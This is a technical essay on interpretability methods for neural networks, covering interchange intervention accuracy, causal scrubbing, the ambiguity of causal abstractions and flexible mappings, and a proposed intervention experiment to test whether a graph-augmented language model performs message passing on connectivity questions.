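Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical goal as approximate causal abstraction, which comes in degrees. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model and the algorithm give the same output:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of swaps with matching outputs}}{\text{number of swaps}}$$

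If every source is identical to its base, the score only measures how often the algorithm and the model agree without any swap. A similar problem arises when many swaps leave the algorithm's answer unchanged. If 70 of 100 swaps do so, a lookup model whose answers never change would score 70% while failing all 30 swaps that could reveal message passing. Researchers should therefore report results on those 30 separately.

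A low score isn't decisive either. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that testing the wrong assignment of variables to neurons can miss causal structure that exists. Since a model could perform a round of message passing in any of several layers, searching over layers is reasonable, as long as the final score comes from graphs not used in the search.

### Causal scrubbing

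An interchange intervention usually tests one or two variables. Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once, by changing everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published by an AI safety group in 2022, sets out the method:

1. Draw the model's computation as a graph, and draw the hypothesis as a smaller graph whose nodes correspond to parts of the model.
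2. Start at the output and work back towards the input. For each part that represents a variable, use its activation from another input on which the variable has the same value.
3. For each part that the hypothesis leaves out, use its activation from a random input.
4. Measure how much of the model's performance remains.

If the model handles the path A–B–C by message passing, C's state after round two depends only on the states of B and C after round one. One can test this by taking B's state from any graph where B has collected the same letters and replacing everything else that C reads, including A's position, with activations from random graphs. A model that relays A's letter through B should still answer correctly. If C instead reads the letter directly from A, it will receive a random one.

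In the Graph Transformer Language Model, the biases between nodes that aren't neighbours should also come from random graphs, because one round of message passing requires only information about which nodes are neighbours. Otherwise, the model could still look up the answer in those biases, and a false hypothesis would pass.

Results so far give reason to distrust neat explanations. Redwood Research tested a detailed account of how a small transformer decides whether parentheses balance. On a scale where 0% is the loss with shuffled labels and 100% is the original model's loss, different parts of the account recovered 84% and 88% of the performance, but the complete account recovered only 72%. More detailed hypotheses permit more replacements, so they have more chances to fail.

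For induction heads in a two-layer model, the standard description, that the head matches a single token, recovered only 35%. The score rose to 86% after Redwood Research revised the description to allow matches of three consecutive tokens and additional routes for information. A head's attention map could have looked like textbook induction even though the standard description was incomplete. The description "this head averages over neighbours" might be incomplete in the same way.

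Passing the test doesn't prove a hypothesis, because causal scrubbing can't separate variables that always agree in the data. On graphs made of cliques, for example, one round of message passing and a component lookup can pass equally well. A false hypothesis can also pass if it leaves out parts of the model that normally work against the right answer. The method also swaps only states for which the variable has exactly the same value. This is easy for sets of letters but difficult for averages, which rarely match exactly.

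One of the researchers who developed scrubbing later concluded that interpretability research won't produce very faithful explanations of anything larger than toy models, and recommended judging such work by its practical uses. Someone pointed out in reply that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up well under scrubbing. Brinkmann and colleagues' account of backward chaining also recovered nearly all of their model's performance on short paths. The connectivity task is simple enough for a similar attempt, but the Graph Transformer Language Model is far larger than those models.

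### Several algorithms can fit the same network

Even a perfect score may not identify a single algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively.

Researchers tested two algorithms for XOR against a network and found perfect matches for both, with 159 ways to place the algorithms' variables in the network. They also worked in the other direction, starting from the network, and found 85 parts that could each compute XOR alone. Each part had about 536 possible interpretations on average.

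The ambiguity grew with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Training the network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. If an explanation only has to predict or control a model's behaviour, it may not matter that other explanations work equally well. Researchers who want a unique explanation could combine several kinds of evidence or use stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for every part they leave out. Some ambiguity may be unavoidable, as in physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics make the same predictions.

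The first response doesn't help much with message passing, because a head that passes messages should fail differently from one that does a lookup, for instance when the biases don't cover the distance between two nodes.

XOR is also unusually ambiguous because it has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise. Graphs offer many more ways to tell two algorithms apart. Message passing and component lookup give the same answers on the path A–B–C, but they respond differently when B's state changes. Choosing between these two doesn't require ruling out every possible algorithm, but a good score for message passing is evidence only against the alternatives that the test could have distinguished from it.

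### Flexible mappings can fit almost any algorithm

A more serious objection is that the rule for translating neurons into variables can be too flexible. Information about B's neighbours may be spread over all the entries of B's vector, so researchers often train a mapping that rearranges the vector before they swap part of it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. We would then learn nothing about how a network works by showing that an algorithm is a causal abstraction of it.

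The theorem assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs produce different states in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has a state that leads to it. It also assumes that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's order of computation.

For example, if every graph leaves a different state at B, a sufficiently complex mapping can recognise the entire graph from that state. The mapping can then compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap and choose a state that makes the network give this answer, even if the network itself never used the algorithm.

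The experiments by Sutter and colleagues go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task, which is to choose between two names in a sentence. Complex mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, and high accuracy on two small trained models that had failed to learn the task.

Linear mappings, which can only rotate the vector, followed the model's actual performance more closely as training progressed. They still sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they can also mislead. Complex mappings did badly on names that had not appeared in training, so it is useful to require good results on new names or new graphs. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think the model stores the relevant information linearly, but they offer no general rule for how complex a mapping may be.

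If a graph-augmented model keeps each node's tokens separate, one can avoid most of the problem by swapping the whole vectors at B's tokens, the natural place to look for what B has collected. This needs no trained mapping that could solve the task instead of the model. The source must use the same letters as the base, or the swap would also change B's own letter. The experimenter still has to choose a layer, but separate test graphs can control for that choice.

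### A proposed test for the Graph Transformer Language Model

The following test is a proposal, and its predictions are not experimental results. It compares four explanations of how the model answers connectivity questions:

- **Message passing:** nodes collect letters from their neighbours over several rounds.
- **Component lookup:** the biases already show which nodes are connected, and heads read this in one step.
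- **Degree shortcut:** the model guesses from how many neighbours each node has.
- **Unused pattern:** the displayed head's attention follows the graph, but the answer doesn't depend on it.

The last explanation concerns only one head, so it could be true alongside any of the others. Applying each intervention to that head alone would test it.

First, one would test Vajda's original model on long chains, which may be unlike anything in its training data. One would then train five new models from different random biases, on a mixture of chains, rings, trees and cliques. Llama's weights would stay frozen, as in the original experiment. If these models can't learn chains, one would train adapters as well.

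In the new models, the prompt node should be able to attend only to itself and the two nodes in the question. Otherwise, it could collect information from nodes in the middle of the chain, which would make the timing of messages hard to interpret.

Each test graph has two separate chains of 12 nodes, which uses 24 of the 26 letters. Half the questions are about two nodes in the same chain. The other half use nodes at the same positions in different chains, so the numbers of neighbours don't help answer the questions.

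| Intervention | Message passing | Component lookup | Degree shortcut | Unused pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use long chains | Right up to a limit that rises steadily with the number of layers | Right at every distance the biases cover | About 50% right | The head follows the chains even when the answer is wrong |
| Cut biases to one hop | Answers stay right | "Yes" becomes "no" for pairs that are not neighbours | No change | The head's map changes, but the answers don't |
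| Block the middle edge, layer by layer | "Yes" becomes "no", and distant pairs need the edge to reopen earlier | No change | No change | No change |
| Swap the middle node's value vectors | "Yes" becomes "no" | No change | No change | No change |
| Remove the displayed head | Accuracy falls, most for distant pairs, if the head carries messages | Accuracy falls at all distances, if the head does the lookup | No change, unless the head detects degree | No change |

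### How to carry out the interventions

To measure reach in the first row, one can allow attention between lettered nodes only in the first few layers, then add layers one at a time. Each added layer should extend the reach of message passing by a fixed number of hops. That number could be two if the prompt node compares the letters collected at both ends, because each layer lets both ends collect letters from one hop farther away.

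To keep a head's one-hop information and hide the rest, one can replace each of its biases with one of two averages, one for neighbours and one for all other pairs. The prompt node needs its own averages, with the same value for both nodes in the question whether the answer is yes or no. Deleting the longer-range biases would give the model unfamiliar attention scores.

As a control, one would instead average separately over connected and unconnected pairs, and use different prompt-node averages for "yes" and "no" questions, which preserves the information a lookup needs. If accuracy falls here too, the averaging itself has damaged the model, and the one-hop result is not evidence against lookup.

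The third intervention blocks attention in both directions across the middle edge, starting in the first layer, and reopens the edge after a chosen layer. Once a letter has crossed the middle edge, it needs three more hops to reach the end of a seven-hop route, but only one more on a three-hop route. If each layer performs one round, the edge must therefore reopen two layers earlier for the longer route.

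This timing also helps detect path merging, in which nodes soon begin to read from distant nodes. Blocking the middle edge in every layer should change the answers under path merging too. But after the edge reopens, an end node could read directly from a node beside the edge, so the deadline should depend much less on distance.

For the value swap, the source is a run with the same letters in which the middle node has no edges. In every layer of the base run, the swap replaces this node's value vectors with those from the source, but only where other nodes read from it. The attention weights should stay fixed at their base-run values so that the swap changes only what the middle node sends.

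Heads that do a component lookup may also move letters, but they can take them directly from the node at the other end of the route, so the swap should target a node in the middle. One should also run the reverse swap, on a base that lacks an edge beside the middle node. If values from an intact chain make the model answer "yes" about two nodes that no path connects, that would be strong evidence for message passing. Each question should be asked with the two nodes in both orders, in case the model checks only the first one.

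To remove the displayed head, one would replace its output with the output it gives on another graph. In the new models, the displayed head is the one whose attention best matches the edges on a separate set of 200 graphs. One would compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing each of the other 31 heads in its layer. Since other heads may compensate for the removed head, one should also remove all the heads with a similar pattern together.

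### Sample sizes and controls

Vajda's needle-in-a-graph experiment is a good guide to sample size. It used 200 graphs per setting and compared results on the same graphs with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the graphs where the answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

For the chains, each model gets 4,400 questions, with 200 "yes" questions at each of the 11 possible distances and an equal number of "no" questions. At 50% accuracy, 200 questions give a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The paired test is more sensitive. If six answers change from right to wrong and none change back, the p-value is about 0.03. Searching all 512 heads requires a stricter threshold, and meeting it would take 15 such changes.

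The researcher should test the blocks and swaps on questions that the model answered correctly before any intervention, using 200 questions at each of four distances, such as 3, 5, 7 and 9 hops. The researcher would choose the layers and heads using graphs that don't appear in these tests, and would report results for each of the five trained models separately, because the models may have learned different methods.

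Two reference models can show whether the interventions work:

- In the relay model, lettered nodes can attend only to themselves and their neighbours, and all biases contain only one-hop information. It can answer questions about distant nodes only by passing information along the edges.
- In the lookup model, lettered nodes can't attend to one another at all, but the prompt node keeps its full biases. It can answer only by reading the biases.

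The block and the value swap should change the relay model's answers but not the lookup model's. If the relay model can't learn the chains, the researcher needs another positive control, such as a model with hand-chosen weights.

Each intervention also needs a control. One can block an edge in the irrelevant chain, or swap in values from a run where the letters are the same and only the irrelevant chain's edges differ. Neither change should affect a model that passes messages along edges. If either does, the intervention is disturbing the model in some other way.

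### What would refute the claim

The strong claim would fail for a trained model that answers at least 90% of the chain questions correctly if at most 10 of its 200 "yes" answers change when the middle edge stays blocked in every layer, and at most 10 change after the value swap. Ten changes would put the true rate of change below about 9%, with 95% confidence. If the model were simulating message passing, nearly all the answers would change. The result counts only if the same interventions change at least 90% of the relay model's answers.

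The claim would also fail if a model were accurate for neighbours but no better than chance for nodes two or more hops apart. Such a model might do a single round of message passing, but it can't be using several rounds to find connected nodes.

A drop in accuracy alone should not count as support for the claim. At least 80% of the answers should follow the algorithm's prediction in both directions of the swap, counting only swaps that change the algorithm's answer. The deadline for reopening the middle edge should also move earlier as distance increases. The 80% threshold is a judgement, so the researcher should fix it before running the test. A result between the two thresholds could mean that the model combines message passing with lookup. Repeating the swaps with the longer-range biases averaged out would show whether the model depends more on messages when it can't look up the answer.
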